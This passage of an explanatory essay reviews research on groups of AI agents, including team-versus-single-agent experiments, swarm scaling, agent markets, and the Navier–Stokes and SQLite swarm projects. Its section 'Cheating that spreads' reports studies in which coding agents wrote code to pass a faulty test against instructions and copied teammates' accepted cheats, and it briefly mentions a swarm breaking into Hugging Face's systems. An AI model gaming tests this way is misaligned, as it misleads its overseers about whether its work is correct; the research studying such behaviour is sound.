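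The test also suggests how to find out whether societies of thought need separate members. Researchers could give each voice its own chain of thought, show it only the messages the others choose to send, and use the same total number of tokens as a single chain. If the separate voices solved more problems than the single chain, the separation would be helping. If they didn't, imitating a discussion might just be a good way for one reasoner to think.

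## Controlled experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can easily test AI agents on the same task alone and in a team, without any memory of the first attempt affecting the second. A person would remember the first attempt. Researchers can also copy one model, give every copy the same tools, fix the total compute and change only how the copies work together.

### One agent against four kinds of team

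Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. (They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied societies of thought.) They arranged each model in five ways:

- A single agent worked alone.
- Independent agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them.
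- In a centralised team, a coordinator split up the task and checked what the other agents sent back.
- In a decentralised team, agents debated as equals until they agreed.
- A hybrid team had a coordinator, but its other agents could also talk to each other.

The six tests produced 260 combinations instead of 270 because Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two tests. The table gives average scores for single agents and the relative change with two kinds of team.

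| Test | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

In financial analysis, agents working under a coordinator scored 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read the news about a merger while another read the company's filings and a third looked at its operations. A single agent did these tasks one after another and ran out of budget before looking deeply at any of them.

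The Minecraft tasks were short chains of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work. The average change across all six tests and all kinds of team was −0.3%.

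Teams did badly partly because messages between agents used up a fixed token budget. Kim and colleagues write that every arrangement had about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A single agent took about seven turns, with nearly 700 tokens for each, while a hybrid team took 44 turns, with about 110 tokens for each. Few real projects have such a tight budget, so these results may exaggerate how much coordination hurts performance in projects with larger budgets.

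The budgets were also probably unequal. Kim and colleagues report 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralised teams, although the two succeeded almost equally often. That would mean the teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, extra compute explains part of the gain in finance, and the losses elsewhere look even worse.

### Rules for choosing a team

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the results and concluded that adding agents makes results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. When one agent already succeeds often, a team has little room to improve on it and still has to spend effort on coordination. On the software and command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test.

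The exact figure is less reliable because it depends on an estimate of the basic effect of adding agents, and the true effect could easily be zero or negative. The interaction behind the threshold was also no longer clearly significant once the analysis accounted for all the data coming from only six tests. The threshold has exceptions in both directions. Decentralised teams improved on single agents by 5.6% in the office tasks, where single agents scored 62.9%, and centralised teams did worse than single agents in the command-line tasks, where single agents scored 34.4%.

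Another widely quoted result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times in a centralised team. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra computation their coordination failures caused. They suggest that a coordinator catches many mistakes before they spread, but they don't measure how often the final answer is wrong. Independent agents failed 63% of the time, 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed 53% of the time.

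The formula explains only 37% of the variation in results that it wasn't fitted to (R² = 0.373). A simpler formula, based on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so measuring how the agents coordinated adds almost nothing. The full formula is better at ranking the five arrangements, and picks the best one 87% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

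All nine models are now old. The newest were from the generation of GPT-5, whose time horizon was a small fraction of GPT-6 Astra's. Stronger models may be better at working together, but they may also need less help with a given task. Kim and colleagues found signs that they need less help when they varied the number of agents from one to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when the agents debated as equals.

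### Debates, votes and shared mistakes

Agents can also answer the same question and compare answers. In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues tested a form of debate in which three copies of a model solved school mathematics problems, read each other's solutions and answered again. One copy alone got 77% right, a majority vote got 81% and debate got 85%. The test used only about a hundred problems, so the gap between voting and debate could have been luck.

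Later tests mostly favoured voting over debate. Kim and colleagues cite work by Andries Smit and colleagues in which debate did not reliably beat taking one model's most common answer. In 2025 Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues separated the effects of voting and debate on seven sets of questions and found that voting alone produced most of the gain that others had credited to debate.

A simple case shows why discussion can add so little. Suppose three of five copies of a model have the right answer. A majority vote would be correct. If each copy instead reads all five answers and adopts one at random, on average three will still be right, but the majority will be right only 68% of the time. Discussion helps when right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, as in Laughlin's code-breaking problems, where members could check a suggestion. But copies of one model may find the same wrong argument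 convincing.

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in 2025. On one collection of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Voting can't remove an error that all the models share, so a vote among the best models may improve accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent.

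Mixing models therefore may not provide much diversity. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on the web-search test. Centralised teams of strong and weak models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the strong model. Decentralised mixed teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

### What ten times as many agents achieve

Toby Ord examined larger groups in the essay *Swarm Scaling* (2026), treating a swarm as another way to use compute on a problem, alongside letting one agent think for longer. According to a summary in the newsletter *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well. Each agent therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm, working in parallel, could in theory finish in about half the time.

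This gives a value for λ, the exponent that measures how much parallel workers lose. Four agents were twice as fast as one, so

4^λ = 2, and λ = 0.5

Ord's wider estimate is that using ten times as many agents helps as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. That puts λ between 0.48 and 0.70. The table shows what this range would mean for larger swarms if λ stayed the same.

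| Agents | Equivalent increase in one agent's tokens | Total tokens for the same result, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 5 times | 2 to 3.3 times |
| 100 | 9 to 25 times | 4 to 11 times |
| 1,000 | 27 to 125 times | 8 to 37 times |

The last row is the least certain because, as Amdahl's law implies, λ falls as a group grows if part of the work is serial. On these figures, a swarm makes sense when time is short. Otherwise, one agent gets the same result more cheaply, as long as it can keep making progress over a very long task.

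Ord had hoped that λ would be lower for AI agents, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. The estimate is instead close to the 0.75 that Bloom and colleagues tried for human researchers. Trammell's question about the ceiling on useful parallel research remains open, because tasks that agents can finish today may be easier to split among them than the work of inventing new AI methods.

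Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects better coordination to raise the returns from using groups of agents. Clark cites a swarm that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face as a case of agents achieving more together than the sum of their separate efforts. The example shows what a swarm can do, but measuring how much the swarm contributed would require having one agent attempt the same break-in with the same budget.

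### Faster or more able

Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that more agents mainly add speed. They can solve many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. Naam compares experimental curves with the assumptions in forecasts of an intelligence explosion, first for up to 100 agents and then extended to a billion. In this comparison, Naam finds that the forecasts assume far larger gains than the curves suggest.

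The shape of the curve matters a great deal at that scale. If each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, a billion agents gain nine times as much as ten agents. If the gain instead follows N^0.5, a billion agents gain more than 14,000 times as much as ten. Both figures are extrapolations, because no experiment has come close to a billion agents, and Naam acknowledges that the data are thin.

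Naam and Ord can both be right, because they are measuring different things. Suppose a model's score on a test rises by 10 points each time it uses ten times as many tokens, and λ is 0.6. Using a thousand agents then has the same effect as giving one agent 63 times as many tokens. The group matches the single agent's score 63 times as fast, but if it works for as long as the single agent did, it scores only 18 points higher. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually measure research effort, while experiments usually report test scores, which can rise modestly even when effort increases greatly. This difference probably explains some of the gap in Naam's comparison.

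Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This is a reason not to treat tokens as a measure of output. It is not an estimate of λ, because experiments also need computers and the tokens were also used for many other kinds of work.

The economics blogger Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, doubts that the limits of swarms matter much while the underlying models keep improving so quickly. Brown's judgement that the swarm deserved at most 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes solution fits this view. Giansiracusa (2026) argues the opposite in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, placing the frontier in what a colony of models can do together. It is hard to tell from famous successes which view is right, because the companies with the strongest models also tend to have the largest swarms.

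### The shape of the task

A single value of λ does not capture the large differences between tasks. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps, in which an agent can start a step only after the steps it depends on are finished. A typical network has 723 steps in 17 layers, and steps in the deepest layer take ten times as long as the first step. Whenever an agent runs out of ready steps, a coordinator starts a new agent on another step.

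Chai chose the pattern of connections to match two real searches by AI agents, one for a better way to train language models and one for a better way to train image generators. Most changes near the start of a search are improvements, but in the deepest layer only about one in three is. The best result usually comes about nine-tenths of the way down a long chain.

These settings limit how much adding agents can speed up the work. The average step takes about four units of time, so one agent would need roughly 3,000 units to finish all 723 steps. But the deepest steps depend on a chain through all 17 layers, which takes about 94 units however many agents there are. A swarm could therefore finish the whole network at most about 30 times as fast as one agent.

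Chai scores each run by the share of steps finished and by the value of the best finished step. The first score matters to a company checking thousands of files for mistakes, and the second to a laboratory looking for one excellent training method. More agents can cover more of the network without reaching the end of the best chain much sooner. The simulation is useful for comparing ways to organise a swarm, but its agents don't misunderstand each other or overwrite each other's work, so real swarms should do worse.

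Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, measured how token use changes with team size by giving teams of 1 to 32 agents eight web applications to build. Tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams, while the total rose throughout. The token counts don't measure the quality of the software, so they don't show that eight is the best team size. But the rise in tokens per agent suggests that beyond about eight agents, each one spends more tokens dealing with the size of the team.

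### Training agents to coordinate

Most of these teams followed arrangements that people had written in advance. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would soon train models to decide for themselves how many helpers to start and what to give them. Developers had made a similar change before, when they stopped telling models to "think step by step" and trained them to do it unprompted.

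Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this with Kimi K2.5 within months. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists it as the only industrial system in its survey whose makers openly describe training the coordinator by reinforcement learning. The coordinator can start up to 100 helpers, which can take up to 1,500 steps in total. K2.5's successor, K2.6, can start up to 300 helpers. *SwarmBench* (2026) reserves the term "agent swarm" for systems like these, which create different helpers as the task requires instead of using a fixed team.

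Moonshot trained only the coordinator and left the helpers unchanged. To keep the coordinator from starting helpers it didn't need, Moonshot counted "critical steps", which are the coordinator's own steps plus those of the slowest helper at each stage. If the coordinator takes 2 steps and starts three helpers that take 5, 8 and 10, the count is 12, although the agents took 25 steps in total. Starting a fourth helper reduces the count only if it takes over some of the slowest helper's work.

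According to Moonshot, running Kimi K2.5 as a swarm of agents raised its score on a hard web-search test from 60.6% to 78.4%. But a single agent scored 74.9% when it cleared old material out of its context as it worked, so most of the gain came from using limited memory better. Moonshot also reported that swarms finished some tasks up to 4.5 times as fast, which fits the view that their main benefit is speed.

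A coordinator may help even if it contributes no ideas. *SwarmResearch* (2026) describes a system for open-ended problems in which a coordinator directs helpers that explore different lines of work. With the same budget of $50 per task, the system outperformed another multi-agent system on 10 of 15 tasks and tied on two. In a simplified version, the coordinator could only choose which earlier solution a helper should try to improve. The cheap model used for the helpers did poorly even at that, so the researchers used a stronger model as the coordinator. Judging which idea deserves more effort seems to be a difficult skill in itself.

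### Markets of agents

Hayek's argument about prices suggests a way for agents to work without a coordinator. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for the right to take the next step. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and keeps any reward. The agents all run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, which specify when to bid and what to do.

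Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver then bids 5 and a checker bids 6, and the answer earns a reward of 10. The planner pays 2 and receives the solver's 5, for a profit of 3. The solver receives the checker's 6, for a profit of 1, and the checker receives the reward, for a profit of 4. The planner can thus earn money for useful early work without anyone having to judge the plan. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 6. Agents that often lead to failures go bankrupt, and the system replaces them. Rich agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

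Qi and colleagues limited each agent, for example by giving it only one of the four tools for a financial task. After 30 practice tasks, a market of these agents scored 60%, compared with 45% for a single agent with all four tools and 50% for a debate. In mathematics, a market of small Llama agents improved from 15.9% to 57.0%, while the same model working alone scored 51.9%.

However, 57.0% was the best run's score, and the average run scored 43.9%, below the single agent's score. The market also improved with practice, while the agent that scored 45% in finance had no such training. A fairer comparison is with a single agent that improved itself with practice, which scored 50% in finance, still below the market. The experiment is good evidence that agents can learn to divide a task through payments, but weaker evidence that a market is better than one well-trained agent.

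A market has a clearer advantage when its members have different information. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) tested a market in which four kinds of publisher each held documents that the others lacked, and another agent bought what it needed to write an answer. All the agents used a small model. The market closed 82% of the performance gap between that model and a much larger one, at about a tenth of the larger model's cost.

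*MarketBench* (2026) points out that bidding works only if the bidders can judge their own costs and limits accurately, and models are often overconfident. Human markets solve this problem more easily. Qi and colleagues avoid it by fixing each agent's bid when it joins, just high enough to win its first auction, and letting bankruptcy remove the bad agents.

### Specialisation or parallel work

In Kim, Gu and colleagues' financial test, independent agents gained 57% without communicating, about 70% of the gain achieved with a coordinator. Decentralised agents, which debated but had no coordinator to divide the task, gained 74.5%. The coordinator's division of labour therefore added little to what several agents could achieve with some discussion. In Minecraft, dividing the task into roles contributed to the poor results.

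Many reports of large gains from teams don't separate the effect of organisation from that of extra compute. Anthropic's research system, which uses several copies of Claude, did 90.2% better than a single copy on the company's own test but used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI attributes many such gains to the extra tokens, but notes that a single agent might not have been able to use so many, because models perform worse with very long texts. In that case, parallel agents would help because each has a fresh, short context, not because any is an expert.

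Assigning a role to a copy of a model doesn't add to its knowledge, so a copy told to act as an accountant knows no more accounting than one told to act as a lawyer. Wu, Liang and Hu gave agents specialised roles and restricted who could talk to whom, following Brooks's suggestion that a programming team should work like a surgical team. Their system's output was competitive in quality with that of other multi-agent systems and cost a similar amount, but took longer to produce.

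Specialisation makes more sense when the members differ in their documents, tools or price. The software company Cursor has its strongest models plan a large programming task and cheaper ones carry it out, because, as *Cursor Agent Swarms* explains, few parts of such a task need the best model. This is Garicano's hierarchy with the cost of running a model in place of the cost of training a specialist. On web search, however, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than the reverse. Whether the expensive model should plan or execute probably depends on which is harder.

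The controlled evidence so far supports parallel work more strongly than specialisation. A better test of specialisation, which none of these experiments quite matches, would give two groups the same model, total tokens and number of agents, and let only one group divide the task by subject.

### Cheating that spreads

Interaction can also make agents worse in ways that studying a single agent would miss. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault.

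When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file that listed their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, and other models were less influenced by their teammates' cheating. GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate rose from 17% to 58% after it saw one accepted cheat, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

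Agents may copy a cheat because acceptance looks like permission, or because the cheat shows them a method that works. Vaid found evidence for both. When lone agents were told in one sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. But even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, about a third of the agents that saw those cheats copied them.

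Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of agents were cheating. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. In smaller teams, one warning reduced the number of cheats from 61 out of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. A warning was much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat.

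Henrich's net-makers keep their skills by copying what works, and the agents in these experiments copied a bad solution in much the same way. Some members of a human team would probably refuse to go along, but these agents were copies of the same model, so if one finds an accepted cheat persuasive, the others are likely to as well.

The experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. In a setup closer to ordinary work, Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, hid an approved cheat in a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the cheat, which agrees with Vaid's result for Claude, but it never removed the cheat either.

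## AI collectives and mixed human and AI teams at work

Researchers can repeat an experiment with coding problems hundreds of times, but OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem only once. This success proves that a group of agents can do something remarkable. It is much harder to tell how much the model, the number of agents and their organisation each contributed, because nobody varied them one at a time.

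### The Navier–Stokes swarm

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements, lettered A to D. A and B state that the motion always stays smooth, while C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, state that the smoothness can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved C and D.

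On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that others had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. They had been training a new model for only four days, but it was already doing unusually well in mathematics. They set it to work on all the remaining prize problems and a few others, dividing the agents into groups of different sizes. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove A or B while others tried C or D.

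Nearly 100 agents worked on an easier version of the problem, which uses the Euler equations for a fluid with no viscosity and no outside force. They found a blowup in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The researchers switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available.

The researchers also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received this guidance found the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, could verify.

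The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about 48,000 tokens per message sent. If messages averaged 500 tokens, only about 1% of what the agents wrote was addressed to each other. These figures don't include reading, which may have taken far more effort.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* cites a cost estimate of several million dollars from Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. The blogger Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

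Most of the agents probably didn't work on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours. If the Euler group started with the others, the large transfer of agents came with about 38 hours left. Ten thousand agents working for 38 hours do as much as one agent working at the same speed for 43 years, so finishing within a week required many agents. It is less clear that a smaller group couldn't have found the proof with more time. The Euler group solved a famous problem with about 5,000 agent-hours, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe a group of that size spending longer on Navier–Stokes.

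### The dispute over credit

The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. They worked in their own time and used several companies' AI models.

According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on a method by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) explains that the method builds a flow by adding smaller and smaller ripples. The existing flow amplifies each new ripple until that ripple dominates, just as the next one is added. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had produced a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but the outside force was too irregular to meet the conditions of the prize.

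Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had learned of this direction from his work with Alpöge, because hardly anyone else was trying to get a blowup with a smooth force. The pair had also put their drafts into Codex. But he wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether the company had used their data, and was not accusing anyone. He also said that Bubeck had wanted Alpöge removed as an author, and Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* describes the accusations and denials.

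OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and it recognises their priority on the Euler equations with an outside force. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the two approaches appeared to be different, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), but Buckmaster disputes this.

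Even if OpenAI's version is entirely correct, the swarm's result depended partly on people outside the company. OpenAI tried the problem because of a false rumour that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes. The stored copy of the internet also presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, so the agents could build on accumulated knowledge. If Buckmaster's suspicion is right, the result depended even more on other people's work, but the agents still had to find a proof that nobody had written.

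The episode may also harm the larger collective of mathematicians. Tao warned that people may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour is enough for a company to send thousands of agents after the same problem. The Polymath projects depended on people posting unfinished thoughts in public.

### Smaller teams

Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof qualifies for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that a blowup can happen with no outside force, which is a stronger result because a force of zero is also smooth.

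*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) outlines the proof. The pair computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Experts had thought this approach might work. With Matei Coiculescu, the pair also wrote a readable proof for the Euler equations without an outside force. On the same day, Tao announced that Alpöge had used an internal AI model to produce an enormous proof of the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers.

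These results don't show that two people with good AI tools can do better than 10,000 agents. Tao describes the AI use as heavy but gives no figures, so Buckmaster and Alpöge may also have used thousands of agents. They had ten more weeks than OpenAI's agents, and they knew by then that a blowup was possible with an outside force.

A result in computer science looks more like the work of a single AI model. The minimum spanning tree problem is to connect every point in a network using links with the smallest possible total weight, such as joining a group of towns with the least cable. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found a method whose average running time grows in proportion to the number of possible links, but it relies on random choices. Bernard Chazelle came very close to the same speed without random choices in 2000. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song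 fully reached that speed without them in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026).

Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically the model 6.2 Astra. They checked and simplified the ideas and explained them clearly. This is the best example here of a single model's ability mattering more than a large organisation, though one model can still make many attempts or start helpers.

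None of these cases compares a group with a single agent given the same model, the same problem and the same number of tokens. The problems and models differed, and nobody measured how much the people contributed. The cases are also all successes. OpenAI tried every open prize problem and announced a solution to one, while a mathematician who spends a month with an AI model and makes no progress usually publishes nothing.

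A fair test on Navier–Stokes would be difficult even for OpenAI, because one agent would need decades to write 130 billion tokens. It would be more practical to give 10,000 agents the same budget but prevent them from exchanging messages or insights. If they also found a proof, that would show that communication contributed little to the swarm's success.

### Rebuilding a database

Cursor came closer to isolating the effect of organisation. Earlier in 2026 it had a swarm of AI agents build a web browser, which worked but was far from polished. Its engineers then redesigned how the agents cooperate and gave the old and new swarms the same task, to rebuild the database program SQLite in the programming language Rust. Wilson Lin gives the company's own account of the results in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*.

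The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no access to its code or to the internet. Planner agents split the work into pieces and worker agents wrote the code. Cursor scored the results on millions of database queries with known answers, without telling the agents about the test.

Cursor tried four combinations of models, and the new swarm did better than the old one with each. After four hours, the new swarms passed 73–85% of the test, compared with 11–77% for the old ones. All the new swarms eventually reached 100%. The difference was largest when the model Grok 4.5 did both jobs.

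| Measure, with Grok 4.5 | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Cursor paused it before two hours | Four hours |
| Conflicts between agents' edits | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

The old swarm made changes about 70 times as fast as the new one, but much of that work was wasted. Planners who didn't know about each other designed the same component in different ways, and workers overwrote each other's code. In the new swarm, planners make the design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents, and no two planners may assign work that settles the same question. When two edits conflict, a neutral third agent resolves the conflict. Agents also record surprises in a short guide that every new agent receives.

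Several reviewers check the work, some with the worker's full record and others with only the finished code. Lin found that no single kind of review catches everything, but reviews that miss different things work well together. This result agrees with the formula for averaging.

The models and the time limit were the same in both swarms, so this is good evidence that organisation matters. However, Cursor has a commercial interest in the new design, and Lin seems to describe only one run of each kind. The experiment also compares a well-organised group with a badly organised one. Cursor did run two models alone but graded their work only informally, and Lin draws no conclusions about its quality.

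The clearest benefit of specialisation was lower cost. When GPT-5.5 did both the planning and the work, the project cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. When Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work, the project cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers, and the quality was similar. A cheaper model can apparently follow a good plan, though this may not hold for tasks that are harder to specify than a database with an 835-page manual.

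Lin suspects that swarms benefit more from using memory well than from working in parallel. A planner never fills its context with details of the code, and a worker needs to know only about its own small piece. If Lin is right, dividing a project could be worthwhile even when nobody is in a hurry. But a single agent that cleared out its context achieved most of the gain from Moonshot's swarm on a web-search test, so better memory management might give one agent the same advantage.

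### Paying for more tokens

The research system that Anthropic released in 2025 has a lead agent that plans a search, helper agents that search in parallel, and another agent that adds citations. It did much better than a single agent but used nearly four times as many tokens. According to Epoch AI, it used 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and searching in parallel cut the time spent on complex questions by up to 90%.

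Anthropic's engineers found that the number of tokens used explained about 80% of the variation in performance on a difficult web-search test, by itself. Moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 also helped more than doubling the older model's token budget did. These findings suggest that the system's success came mostly from extra tokens and a better model. But the extra tokens are useful only if the lead agent divides the question sensibly among its helpers. Early versions sometimes started 50 helpers for a simple question, so the engineers wrote instructions on how many to use.

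### Models that organise themselves

Newer models need fewer such instructions. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the University of Pennsylvania, had expected that people would have to design groups of agents almost as carefully as they design companies, but he admits in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) that he was wrong. When he asked Codex for article ideas, it started three agents without being told how many to use. It started thirteen after he described three teams in a few sentences.

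Mollick also describes OpenAI's organisation of the Navier–Stokes effort as "remarkably thin", with a few groups, one change of direction, and Codex passing on the best ideas. The agents worked out the rest. The 10,000 agents did receive little management, but the few decisions people made were important. They included trying both a proof and a disproof, and moving agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result.

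If a better model is also a better organiser, coordination depends partly on individual ability. Suppose a weak model scores 20 on a test whether it works alone or in a swarm, while a strong model scores 50 alone and 70 in a swarm. The swarm adds 20 points, but only for the strong model. This makes it hard to interpret Brown's estimate that the use of many agents deserved at most 10% of the credit for Navier–Stokes, because the agents' ability to work together also came from the model.

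Cursor's results are a reason not to rely on models to organise everything. The same models did much better after people redesigned the swarm. One of the newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had such bad runaway spirals that Cursor left it out of the comparison. Mollick's examples used a later model, GPT-6 Astra, which may have overcome some of these problems. But he didn't test whether thirteen agents produced better ideas than three or one.

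### When people and AI work together

People chose the problems in all of these cases, and Khanna, Putterman and Song also checked and rewrote the AI's work. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments to examine when such partnerships succeed. The experiments had tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone.

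Across the experiments, people and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

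A person working with an AI has to know when to overrule it, which is difficult for someone who is worse at the task than the AI is. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 decisions right. If its human partner corrects 4 of the 10 mistakes but also overrules 9 right answers, the pair gets 85 right.

Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better partner alone when the task was to choose among options. They did somewhat better than either partner when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, and the gain could have been due to chance. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and in nearly all of them the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so they show little about teams that divide the work or about today's models.

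Later trials show that a better AI doesn't automatically make a better team. In a British trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. AI models working alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used their usual sources. Users often left out important details and didn't always accept a correct suggestion. As in the hidden-profile experiments, the participants together had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it in the final answer.

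An AI can also replace a specialist colleague. In 2025 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues published an experiment in which 776 Procter & Gamble employees developed ideas for new products, either alone or in pairs of one person from research and one from the commercial side. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. A human partner therefore added almost nothing to the average score once AI was available, but pairs with AI produced more of the very best ideas.

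Without AI, researchers mostly proposed technical ideas and commercial staff mostly proposed commercial ones, but this difference nearly disappeared when they used AI. The AI seems to have supplied much of the knowledge that people otherwise got from a colleague. The experiment didn't include ideas from the AI alone, so it can't show whether the employees improved on them.

Experienced workers may misjudge how much an AI helps. In 2025 METR had 16 software developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. METR repeated the study with newer tools and reported in 2026 that developers from the first trial now seemed to take about 18% less time with AI. That estimate is uncertain, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without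 AI, so the study left out some of the work AI helped most.

Fixed rules for dividing the work can spare people from deciding when to trust the AI. A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women compared AI-supported breast cancer screening with standard screening. In the AI group, an AI system scored the risk in each mammogram, then usually one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. In the standard group, two radiologists read every image. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. In results published in 2026, 1.55 cancers per thousand women appeared between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. The trial had no group whose mammograms only the AI read, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.
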